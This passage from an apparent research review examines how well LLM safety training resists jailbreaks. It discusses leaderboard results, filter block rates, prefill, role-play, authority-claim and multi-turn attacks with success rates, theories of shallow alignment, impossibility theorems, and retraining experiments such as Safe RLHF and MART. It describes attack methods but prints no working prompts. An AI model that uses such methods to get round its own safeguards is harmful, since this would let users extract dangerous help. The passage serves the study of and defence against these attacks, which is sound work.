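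The dollar amount is also doubtful. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for every model without a universal jailbreak in a given area, although the companies charge different prices. They also give the same figure for an attacker who first screens each combination with eight attempts and for one who always runs all 103. If almost no combinations pass the screen, the first attacker's cost under the printed formula is about a thirteenth of the second's, or roughly $1,100. That would still place Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap to Grok 4.5 would no longer be "over a hundredfold". The absence of any universal jailbreak among 1,500 combinations is stronger evidence than the dollar figure.

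### What Grok's repair and the filters show

SpaceXAI made Grok more resistant to universal jailbreaks in biology but not in the other four areas tested. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. An average over all five areas would have hidden the improvement in biology, and testing only biology would have made Grok 4.5 look far safer than it was.

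The improvement might have come from retraining, a new filter or both. FAR.AI's data offer a clue. The researchers sent each service the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often it blocked them before the model generated an answer. These are the averages for the two kinds of request:

| Area | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
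| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had universal jailbreaks in every area except biology, the only area where their services blocked most plain requests. Filters are therefore a likely reason for the good results in biology. Grok's service also blocked 39% of the plain chemical requests, but chemical weapons were still its cheapest area to jailbreak by the formula, so a weaker filter evidently didn't help much.

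FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had withdrawn the model in June and brought it back with a new classifier. The score measures the whole service, including the classifier. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request before the model could respond, so the results don't show how the model's own training would have handled those requests.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are the best hint that training helped. OpenAI's service let nearly all the plain chemical and explosives requests through to the model, which never gave a harmful answer in ten tries at each. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in those areas. Filters may still explain part of these results, because a filter that lets a plain request through may block a disguised one, and a separate filter may catch a harmful answer after the model writes it. Any remaining credit for training must be shared between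 RLHF and other methods, such as deliberative alignment.

AISI's comparison has the same problem, because the institute attributes the progress it saw to better safety training, extra monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks without separating their effects. Neither the 40-fold increase nor the zeros on FAR.AI's leaderboard can therefore serve as an estimate of what RLHF alone achieves.

Outside testers also have ties to the companies they test. FAR.AI helped OpenAI test GPT-5 and says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its work led to fixes at both OpenAI and Google. A company that has worked with FAR.AI may have had a chance to fix the weaknesses FAR.AI's testers know best, which could make its models look stronger on FAR.AI's tests than on someone else's. Google's model did badly on the leaderboard, so there's no obvious favouritism.

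### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Users can then run them without any separate filters, and AISI notes that users can also cheaply remove the trained refusals. The developer can't fix copies already downloaded. Safety training that holds up without other safeguards matters more for these models than for hosted ones, and tests of these models usually come closer to measuring the training alone.

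Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through the company's own service. The model refused every plain harmful request. Three attacks then succeeded almost every time:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for the previous model | 100% | about 15 minutes |
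| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes |
| Writing the beginning of the model's answer | 99.6% | about 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak is the most informative of these because DeepSeek could have included it in the new model's safety training. Someone had already shared it on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new model unchanged. This failure therefore has little to do with the difficulty of predicting new attacks. Either the company didn't train against the jailbreak or the training didn't work.

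Struppek and colleagues describe the attacks as within reach of people with little skill. That's plainly true of copying a public prompt, but the other two times come from specialists, and a beginner would probably need longer. Jailbreaking reduced the model's ability in biology, chemistry and coding only slightly. FAR.AI even used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for its leaderboard.

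Moonshot took an additional precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later model than the one AISI tested. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities and planned to publish its weights. Reducing an ability is different from training a model to refuse, because a jailbreak can't bring out knowledge the model doesn't have.

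Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals were easy to get around. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they wrote the opening of its answer themselves, with the same short text each time, compliance rose to as much as 99.4%, which fits the idea of shallow safety training. The attack worked in every area they tested, including cybersecurity. These compliance rates don't measure how far Moonshot's cuts had limited the help a jailbroken model could give with hacking.

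A company that hosts its own model can stop users from writing the start of the model's answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write that text, so the developer has to rely on training to make the model resist this attack.

### Single messages and conversations

Cisco has published some of the broadest comparisons between single-message attacks and longer conversations. IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) covered an earlier test of open-weight models, in which attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages. Cisco ran that test with its own assessment tool, AI Defense. The company sells AI security products, so it stands to gain if customers conclude that models need extra protection, which is a reason to look closely at how it chose its attacks.

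In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) extended the comparison to 15 closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. They tested each model with 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks. The table shows the attack success rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
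| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |

Single-message attacks succeeded almost equally often on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. They also succeeded less often on the smaller Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5.4, at about 12% to 13%, than on the full model. This is consistent with AISI's finding that capability is a poor guide to robustness.

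The results for Amazon's three Nova models show that the last column doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. An attacker who may send several messages can always stop after the first, so extra turns shouldn't make the same attack less successful. The large falls for all three models mean that the two tests must differ in other ways, such as the requests or the style of attack. These differences may also explain some of the rises for other models.

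In a cleaner comparison using the same tests, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. A success rate for this model therefore means little unless the tester reports whether reasoning was on. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, two open models were easier to jailbreak with reasoning on, so the effect of reasoning evidently depends on the model.

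Conley and Chang deliberately included prompts known to work well, so their percentages don't estimate how often ordinary misuse succeeds. The harms are also very different from those on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Among single-turn prompts, the models failed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and a model that swears on request is a much smaller problem than one that helps with a nerve agent. The margins of error for the multi-turn attacks are probably too narrow, because they treat each attack as independent when the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model.

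The researchers tested the models through developers' programming interfaces and describe the results as the behaviour of the models themselves, without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product. Their test therefore comes closer than FAR.AI's leaderboard to measuring the effect of training. It still can't separate that effect from the effect of filters, because a developer may run its own filters behind the same interface, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in FAR.AI's tests.

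## Why robustness lags behind new attacks

Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations for why safety training protects poorly against unfamiliar jailbreaks, and many of their experiments are consistent with more than one. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the causes are still not understood well enough and treats the best-known explanation, from the 2023 *Jailbroken* study, as a prominent hypothesis.

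### Two failure modes

Wei and colleagues call the first failure mode "competing objectives". A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt after which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation or would break an instruction that looks harmless.

The researchers tested this idea with matched controls. Telling GPT-4 to open its answer with an agreeable phrase worked on 7 of 32 requests (22%), while telling it to open with a neutral greeting worked on 2 (6%). Forbidding the usual wording of a refusal worked on 8 (25%), and reversing those rules worked on none. With so few requests, the first difference could be chance. On Claude v1.3, the agreeable opening never worked.

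The second failure mode is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training, so a model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. For instance, encoded requests worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 but rarely on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read them. A more capable model can therefore have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks, which is why Wei and colleagues expect neither failure mode to disappear as models grow. They argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

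The 34% success rate for encoding comes from prompts that encoded the request and also asked for an encoded answer. Encoding only the request worked 9% of the time, so an unfamiliar input did little by itself. Encoding only the answer worked 6% of the time. Wei and colleagues suggest that the first words of an answer steer the model towards or away from refusing, an idea that others later developed into a separate explanation.

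The two failure modes are hard to tell apart from outside. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training, so they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, and their strongest attacks combined techniques of both kinds. Shida and colleagues use combined attacks on gpt-oss-20b to test for mismatched generalization, reasoning that a combination falls outside the training data even when each part is familiar. But combining techniques may also increase the pressure on the model to comply.

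Competing objectives also can't fully explain the lag, because Claude v1.3 resisted nearly all the role-play prompts that exploit them on GPT-4. Targeted training can evidently resolve the conflict in favour of safety for a familiar kind of prompt. Wei and colleagues still consider the conflict built in, because the RLHF objective used for InstructGPT includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

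### What the drift penalty leaves behind

The effect of that penalty can be worked out exactly. For a single prompt, with $\pi$ for the trained model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the starting model and $r$ for the reward, RLHF maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

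$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Now let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all answers, and define $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which is a proper probability distribution. The objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It equals the starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero when the reward is finite.

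Suppose harmful answers start with a total probability $p$ and score $\Delta$ lower than all the others. Their probability at the optimum is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}+1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, a gap of 5 reduces a 20% chance of a harmful answer to about 0.2%. If an unfamiliar wording cuts the gap to 1, the chance falls only to about 8%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 2% with a gap of 5 and about 59% with a gap of 1.

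The example makes RLHF look slightly better than it is, because the formula assumes that training reached the optimum for the given prompt. For a prompt unlike those in training, the gap of 1 is a stand-in for the weaker preference the model may have learned.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that the penalty leaves the model able to give harmful answers, and they propose a small change. For harmful prompts, they compare the trained model with the starting model's answers to a safer version of the prompt, which adds an instruction to follow ethical standards. This lowers the starting probability of a harmful answer. If it fell from 20% to 2%, a gap of 1 would leave 0.7% after training instead of 8%.

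In practice the change helped much less than that. On HarmBench, ordinary DPO reduced average attack success from 44.5% to 42.0%, and the modified version reduced it to 37.0%. On 100 AdvBench requests, attack success was 20.9% with the modified version and 28.4% with ordinary DPO. The modified version scored 6.6 on a general helpfulness test, slightly below ordinary DPO's 6.8. The starting probability seems to matter, but most attacks that worked before still worked.

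A model that answers with some randomness can still give harmful answers that training has left with a small probability. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes learning which answer is best from learning the full distribution that the penalty calls for. Under its assumptions, which include a clear margin between the best answer and the rest, RLHF learns the best answer much faster than the full distribution. Once it has learned the best answer to a prompt, a model that always gives its top answer is safe on that prompt, even if some harmful answers keep a small probability.

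Both situations occur in real tests. Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 2 by repeating plain requests up to 100 times, which is what leftover probability would produce. But Wei and colleagues set randomness to zero, and their best combined attack still worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4. That attack must have made compliance more likely than refusal, so a reward gap that shrinks or reverses is a bigger problem than leftover probability.

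### Gaps in the preference data

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward gap of 5 in favor of a refusal means that people would choose the refusal 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 1 means 73%. A disguised harmful request therefore only has to make raters unsure that refusing is better, or shrink the gap in the reward model that stands in for them.

Reward models can also be wrong. If one scored a harmful answer 1 point above a refusal, training with $\beta=1$ would raise that answer's chance from 20% to 40%. Lowering $\beta$ amplifies both correct and incorrect scores. At $\beta=0.1$, scoring the harmful answer 1 point below the refusal leaves it a chance of about 1 in 88,000, but scoring it 1 point above makes it almost certain.

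More feedback should reduce such errors if it covers the relevant features of the prompts and answers. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves a bound on the trained model's shortfall that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of feedback examples, so four times as much feedback halves the bound. The proof depends on that coverage, and a new kind of jailbreak may well fall outside it. The paper warns that applying its guarantees to safety without allowing for an ill-fitting model could lead people to underestimate the errors.

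Coverage also varies by type of harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research in which some categories had more than three times as much safety training data as others. They offer this as a likely reason why the safety-trained Qwen3-4B was much easier to jailbreak in some categories than in others. It's a reasonable guess, but they didn't check whether Qwen's own training data had fewer examples in the categories where it was easier to jailbreak.

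The explanation for the model's weakness against gradient-based search also relies on a gap in the training data. But such a gap is easy to suggest after an attack has worked. A proper test would add the missing examples to the training data and keep everything else the same.

### Safety training only a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer and leaves the rest nearly as it was. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and a version of Google's Gemma began with a single such phrase 96.7% of the time.

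The researchers then took the two base models, which had no safety training, and began their replies with the opening words of a refusal. Llama 2's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can get good results by teaching only the opening.

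Trained models appear to have taken this shortcut. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between each chat model and its base model, token by token, along harmful answers. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. The danger is clear from splitting the probability of a harmful answer in two:

$$P(\text{harmful answer})=P(\text{harmful opening})\times P(\text{the rest}\mid\text{harmful opening})$$

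Suppose training cuts the chance that a model starts its reply with a compliant opening to 0.1%, but leaves a 90% chance that it gives the harmful answer after such an opening. The model then gives the harmful answer 0.09% of the time on its own, and 90% of the time when an attacker can supply the opening.

When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Newer models can still have this weakness, and an attack of this kind got around Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals in 2026. Gradient-based searches usually exploit the same weakness by looking for text that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing.

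Training that deliberately removes a model's refusals provides further evidence. After six steps of training on 100 harmful examples, attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first tokens. In a separate experiment with the same kind of harmful data, attack success was 88.9% after ordinary training but 4.6% when training strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens and only weakly penalised changes to later ones. This experiment is better evidence than the divergence measurements because it manipulated training on the opening tokens and measured the effect on safety.

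Explanations differ for why the training is so shallow. Qi and colleagues point to the data. People writing example answers don't naturally start to help with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the model itself generates. Once RLHF has taught the model to reliably open with a refusal, the model almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the lag through the learning signal. When a model learns to imitate an answer, training pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. After the first words of a refusal, the base model finds the rest easy to predict, so it has little left to learn. Their theorem covers SFT and DPO but not RLHF with a reward model, and it assumes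 that $p$ comes close to 1 at later positions. In their measurements, $p$ was often around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum, so the theorem exaggerates the effect in real models.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) extends the claim to RLHF but gives a different reason: early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive a learning signal from many positions at once. These explanations are compatible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

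### Teaching refusal later in the answer

The obvious remedy is to train models to refuse even after they have begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model was given up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained to continue with the refusal. Otherwise, it was trained to refuse from the beginning. They also included ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

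| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Gradient-based search, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Gradient-based search, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Recovery training worked best against the attack it imitates, and gradient-based search still succeeded almost one time in five.

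Decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), one of the defences that Li and colleagues' human attackers faced, goes further by training a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found that 99.5% of refusals from two Llama 3 chat models contained a refusal word within the first five tokens. DeRTa combines two kinds of training. In one, the model sees the start of a harmful answer, cut off at a random point, and learns to follow it with a refusal. In the other, it learns to make the word "sorry" more likely at every position in the harmful answer, so a single long answer teaches the switch hundreds of times.

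The control model got 6,000 ordinary safety examples and the DeRTa model got 3,000, so both saw the same number of answers, because each DeRTa example contains two. People graded the results of six attacks. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the attacks' average success rate was 70.6% after ordinary safety training and 8.8% after DeRTa, with almost no loss of usefulness.

Yuan and colleagues report that the average attack success rate on a Mistral model fell from 79.1% to 8.7%, but those averages leave out the attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. With that attack included, the average fell from 77.1% to 12.6%. The programming attack still succeeded 32.0% of the time on the Mistral model and 21.5% on Llama 3, while iterative rewriting succeeded 34.0% and 24.0% of the time. Human attackers in a later study by Li and colleagues succeeded on most requests to a DeRTa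 model. Being able to stop partway through an answer is of limited use if the model doesn't recognise the answer as harmful.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether deeper refusals fix shallow training. They trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data. The first learned plain refusals, and the second learned to refuse after a harmful opening, as in Qi and colleagues' method. The third learned to return to a refusal after harmful text interrupted the refusal partway through. Its training always used the interruption most likely to make the model comply. The table gives attack success for harmful text of 25 and 100 tokens.

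| Training | Harmful opening, 25 → 100 tokens | Harmful text inside a refusal, 25 → 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% → 84.3% | 76.6% → 85.8% |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 3.8% → 20.9% | 18.4% → 34.3% |
| Refusal after an interruption | 6.5% → 21.2% | 2.7% → 5.9% |

More training on plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable, so the gains in the other rows come from the kind of example, not just from extra training. Learning to recover from a harmful opening also helped against interruptions, but less. This is a small-scale case of mismatched generalization, measured with training data the researchers controlled. Both attacks mainly threaten open-weight models, because the attacker has to insert text into the model's answer.

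*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes deeper safety training as an arms race, because refusals collapse again once an attacker supplies more text than the training covered. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead lets the effect of training stay concentrated early in the response, where the model writes an assessment of the request and a decision before answering. The divergence from the untrained model is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision, then fades. The paper concludes that this removes the single weak point, but a divergence measurement can't establish that, because an attack that corrupts the assessment might be just as effective as one that replaces the opening.

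### Looking inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal activity help separate these explanations. *HARC* (2026) identifies one direction in that activity associated with recognising harm and another associated with refusing, then tracks both while the model reads different jailbreaks. The two are largely independent, and attacks affect them differently:

| Attack | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading |
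|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Intact | Suppressed |
| Iterative rewriting | Driven negative | Active |
| Disguise as a programming task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The role-play result fits competing objectives, since the model represents the request as harmful and still doesn't refuse. The programming disguise fits mismatched generalization, because the model represents the request much as it would a harmless one. Iterative rewriting doesn't fit either explanation as well. It may remove some of the harm from the request, in which case some of its recorded successes would be false.

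The harm signal returns once the model starts writing its answer. In successful role-play and rewriting attacks, a strong refusal signal also appears at that point, but too late to change the course of the answer. This is what one would expect if safety training were shallow. It may also help explain why DeRTa works as well as it does, since it teaches the model to act on late signs of harm.

These directions are only correlated with the model's behaviour, so an attack that suppresses one may work through a different mechanism. Still, the results make it unlikely that one explanation covers every jailbreak, so fixing one cause could leave others in place.

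### Impossibility arguments

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of safety training can make a model safe. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$P=w\,P_{\mathrm{bad}}+(1-w)\,P_{\mathrm{good}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. Text typical of the bad part is evidence, in the statistical sense, that the bad part is producing the text. Each such sentence multiplies the odds by about $e^d$, where $d$ measures how distinguishable the two parts are. After $n$ sentences, the odds of bad to good are roughly

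$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,e^{dn}$$

These odds grow without limit, however small $w$ is. The theorem states that a prompt of

$$n=\frac{1}{d}\Big(\log\frac{1}{w}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\Big)$$

sentences can bring the model's average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the bad part's guaranteed level of badness. With $d=5$, making the bad part a million times rarer lengthens the prompt by less than three sentences. Choosing the best of 16 answers, as Anthropic's rejection sampling did, adds about half a sentence.

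Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. In their measurements, $d$ was about five times larger for an RLHF model than for a pretrained one. If training reduced $w$ from one in a hundred to one in a billion but raised $d$ from 1 to 5, the prompt needed for even odds of bad behaviour would shorten slightly, from 4.6 sentences to 4.1.

The proof assumes that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that $w$ is above zero. The drift penalty makes the second assumption plausible for RLHF models. The first is harder to check because nobody can extract such a part from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used a separately trained model as a substitute in their experiments, which tested expressions of political opinion and a personality trait. Their framework scores single sentences, which is very different from judging whether instructions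 for making a weapon are accurate.

Su and colleagues, who proposed the changed drift penalty, also have a theorem, under the heading "Jailbreak is unavoidable". They separate what a request is about from how someone words it, and count a jailbreak as successful when the total probability of harmful answers passes a small threshold. The attacker may change only the wording and can shift the model's output probabilities by a distance $\epsilon$. A jailbreak then exists with probability at least

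$$1-\gamma_s\big(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $a_\epsilon$ grows with the attacker's reach and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The term $\gamma_s$ measures how tightly the trained models cluster in the very safe region.

The theorem is weaker than the heading suggests. The probability refers to a model drawn at random from a range of possible trained models, not to repeated attacks on one chatbot. If training concentrates the models strongly enough in the safe region, $\gamma_s$ becomes so large that the bound drops below zero and gives no information. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can move the output by $\epsilon$, but the dispute is about whether anyone can do that to a well-trained model.

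Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, turn the mathematics of RLHF around. Their attacker maximises a reward for unsafe answers, with a penalty that keeps the prompts natural, so the ideal attack has the same form as the RLHF optimum. A simple substitute is to generate $N$ prompts and keep the best. They bound its distance from the ideal attack by

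$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_0)}{N-1}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the ordinary prompt generator and $\rho^*$ the ideal attacker. The bound shrinks as attempts increase.

The formula can't hold in general as a limit on the plain difference in reward. Suppose one prompt in a billion earns a reward of 1,000 and all others earn nothing. The formula allows a difference of only about 0.2 after 101 attempts, but those attempts would almost certainly miss the one prompt that earns the reward. Also, an attacker who comes close to the best available attack is no threat if that attack is weak.

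Beetham and colleagues also define a "Safety-Net", the margin by which an attacked model falls short of a fully unsafe one, and prove an upper bound on it. A small bound would mean that an attack can make the model almost fully unsafe, but a large bound doesn't guarantee safety, because the real margin could still be tiny.

None of these results shows that a deployed service must fail. Limits on prompt length would help little against Wolf and colleagues' attacker, who needs only a few sentences. In the other two frameworks, an attacker may need many tries to get one harmful answer, so limits on attempts matter more. In Beetham and colleagues' tests on mostly older models, the average attack success rate was 33% with one attempt and 79% with 100.

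The theorems also leave out separate safety classifiers. If a filter catches every harmful answer, none reaches the user, and Wolf and colleagues' assumption that $w$ is above zero fails for the service as a whole. Their attack also relies on prompts full of text typical of bad behaviour, which an input filter might easily spot. Nasr and colleagues found in experiments that real filters make mistakes, but this doesn't follow from any of the proofs.

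## Experiments in retraining against new attacks

Developers usually respond to a new jailbreak by adding it to the training data and training again. If the same attack then fails, the model has learned to resist that attack. Researchers have to try attacks that the training left out, from slight variants to different techniques, to find out whether the model has learned anything broader. Of the experiments described here, only Safe RLHF collects new human labels in every round, while the others automate that work.

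### One cycle in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, went through the retraining cycle three times. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples and gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. The cycle has five steps:

1. Find attacks. The first round used prompts mainly from public collections, including the one by Ganguli and colleagues. The model soon handled most of these, so before the second and third rounds the researchers attacked the latest model themselves and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses.
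2. Label answers. The current model wrote three to six answers to each prompt. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness.
3. Update the scoring models. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model.
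4. Retrain the language model to earn a high reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.
5. Test again. People and GPT-4 compared the new model's answers with those of earlier versions, and crowdworkers labelled them safe or harmful.

Crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they ranked helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

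The cost model learns by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w)-C(y_l))+\log\sigma(s_w C(y_w))+\log\sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big]$$

where $C$ is the cost, $y_w$ is the more harmful of two answers, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labelled harmful and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term ranks the answers. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the limit in step 4 a meaning. Retraining then solves

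$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge0}\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

with $J_R$ the average reward and $J_C$ the excess cost, as before. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the model is over the limit and falls once it is under, so training doesn't keep making a safe model more cautious. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round and tightened it to −3 for the other two.

Each round also measured drift from the previous round's model, not the original one. In the idealised formula for the RLHF optimum, the reductions from successive rounds therefore multiply. In the earlier example, one round with a reward gap of 1 cut the chance of a harmful answer from 20% to about 8%, and three such rounds would cut it to 1.2%. Repeated rounds can therefore remove some of the harmful answers that a single round leaves, provided the scoring models keep ranking them lower.

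Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of answers harmful before training and 2.45% after the third round. The paper gives exact rates only for these two points and plots the first two rounds in a chart. According to the cost model, harmful answers declined in both of those rounds, while the third mainly improved helpfulness.

The test set included 10% of the prompts from each round of red teaming. The model hadn't trained on these prompts, but the same researchers had written them in the same sessions as the training prompts, so they test new examples more than new kinds of attack. The 2.45% figure combines results on these prompts with results on ordinary harmful requests. In a later test by Pandit and colleagues, Safe RLHF did badly on new jailbreak prompts, although a rival method's cost model scored the responses.

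Helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points in human comparisons, so the model didn't become safe by refusing everything, but an Elo score doesn't show how often it refused harmless requests that looked dangerous. The cost model's accuracy in separating safe from harmful answers fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second, when the researchers added their own attacks to the data. Answers to these attacks were probably harder to judge, and any mistakes the cost model makes go straight into the next round of training.

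### Automating the search for attacks

Writing attacks by hand is slow, so in *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used a second language model to write them. They began with about 2,400 handwritten prompts, using 1,700 for training and the rest for testing. In each round, the attacking model wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the target model answered them. Two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The researchers trained the attacker on the successful attacks and the target on the answers that scored well on both.

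Ge and colleagues updated the target model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so their experiment tests repeated retraining but not reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model scored as unsafe.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's collection | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
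| New attacks written that round | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The model improved nearly as much on Anthropic's prompts, which came from outside the project, as on the team's own. But people wrote both sets in ordinary language, so the two don't differ much in kind. In the harder test in the last row, the updated attacker still succeeded 32% of the time after two rounds, even though the model by then gave unsafe answers to only 10% of the fixed prompts.

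The fall to 10.2% in the last round could mean that the target had become robust or that the attacker had run out of new kinds of attack. Ge and colleagues stopped there because the attacker found too few successful prompts to train on, and they suspected that further progress would need attacks from outside. The reward model that scored the results had also chosen the training data, so its scores overstate the improvement. By those scores, unsafe answers fell by 85%, but human raters found that they fell by about half on the team's prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

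Helpfulness dropped by 3% to 4% on the team's own harmless prompts and hardly changed on a public set. Training answers had to score well for helpfulness, so the training data contained few curt refusals. Neither set tests whether the model refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

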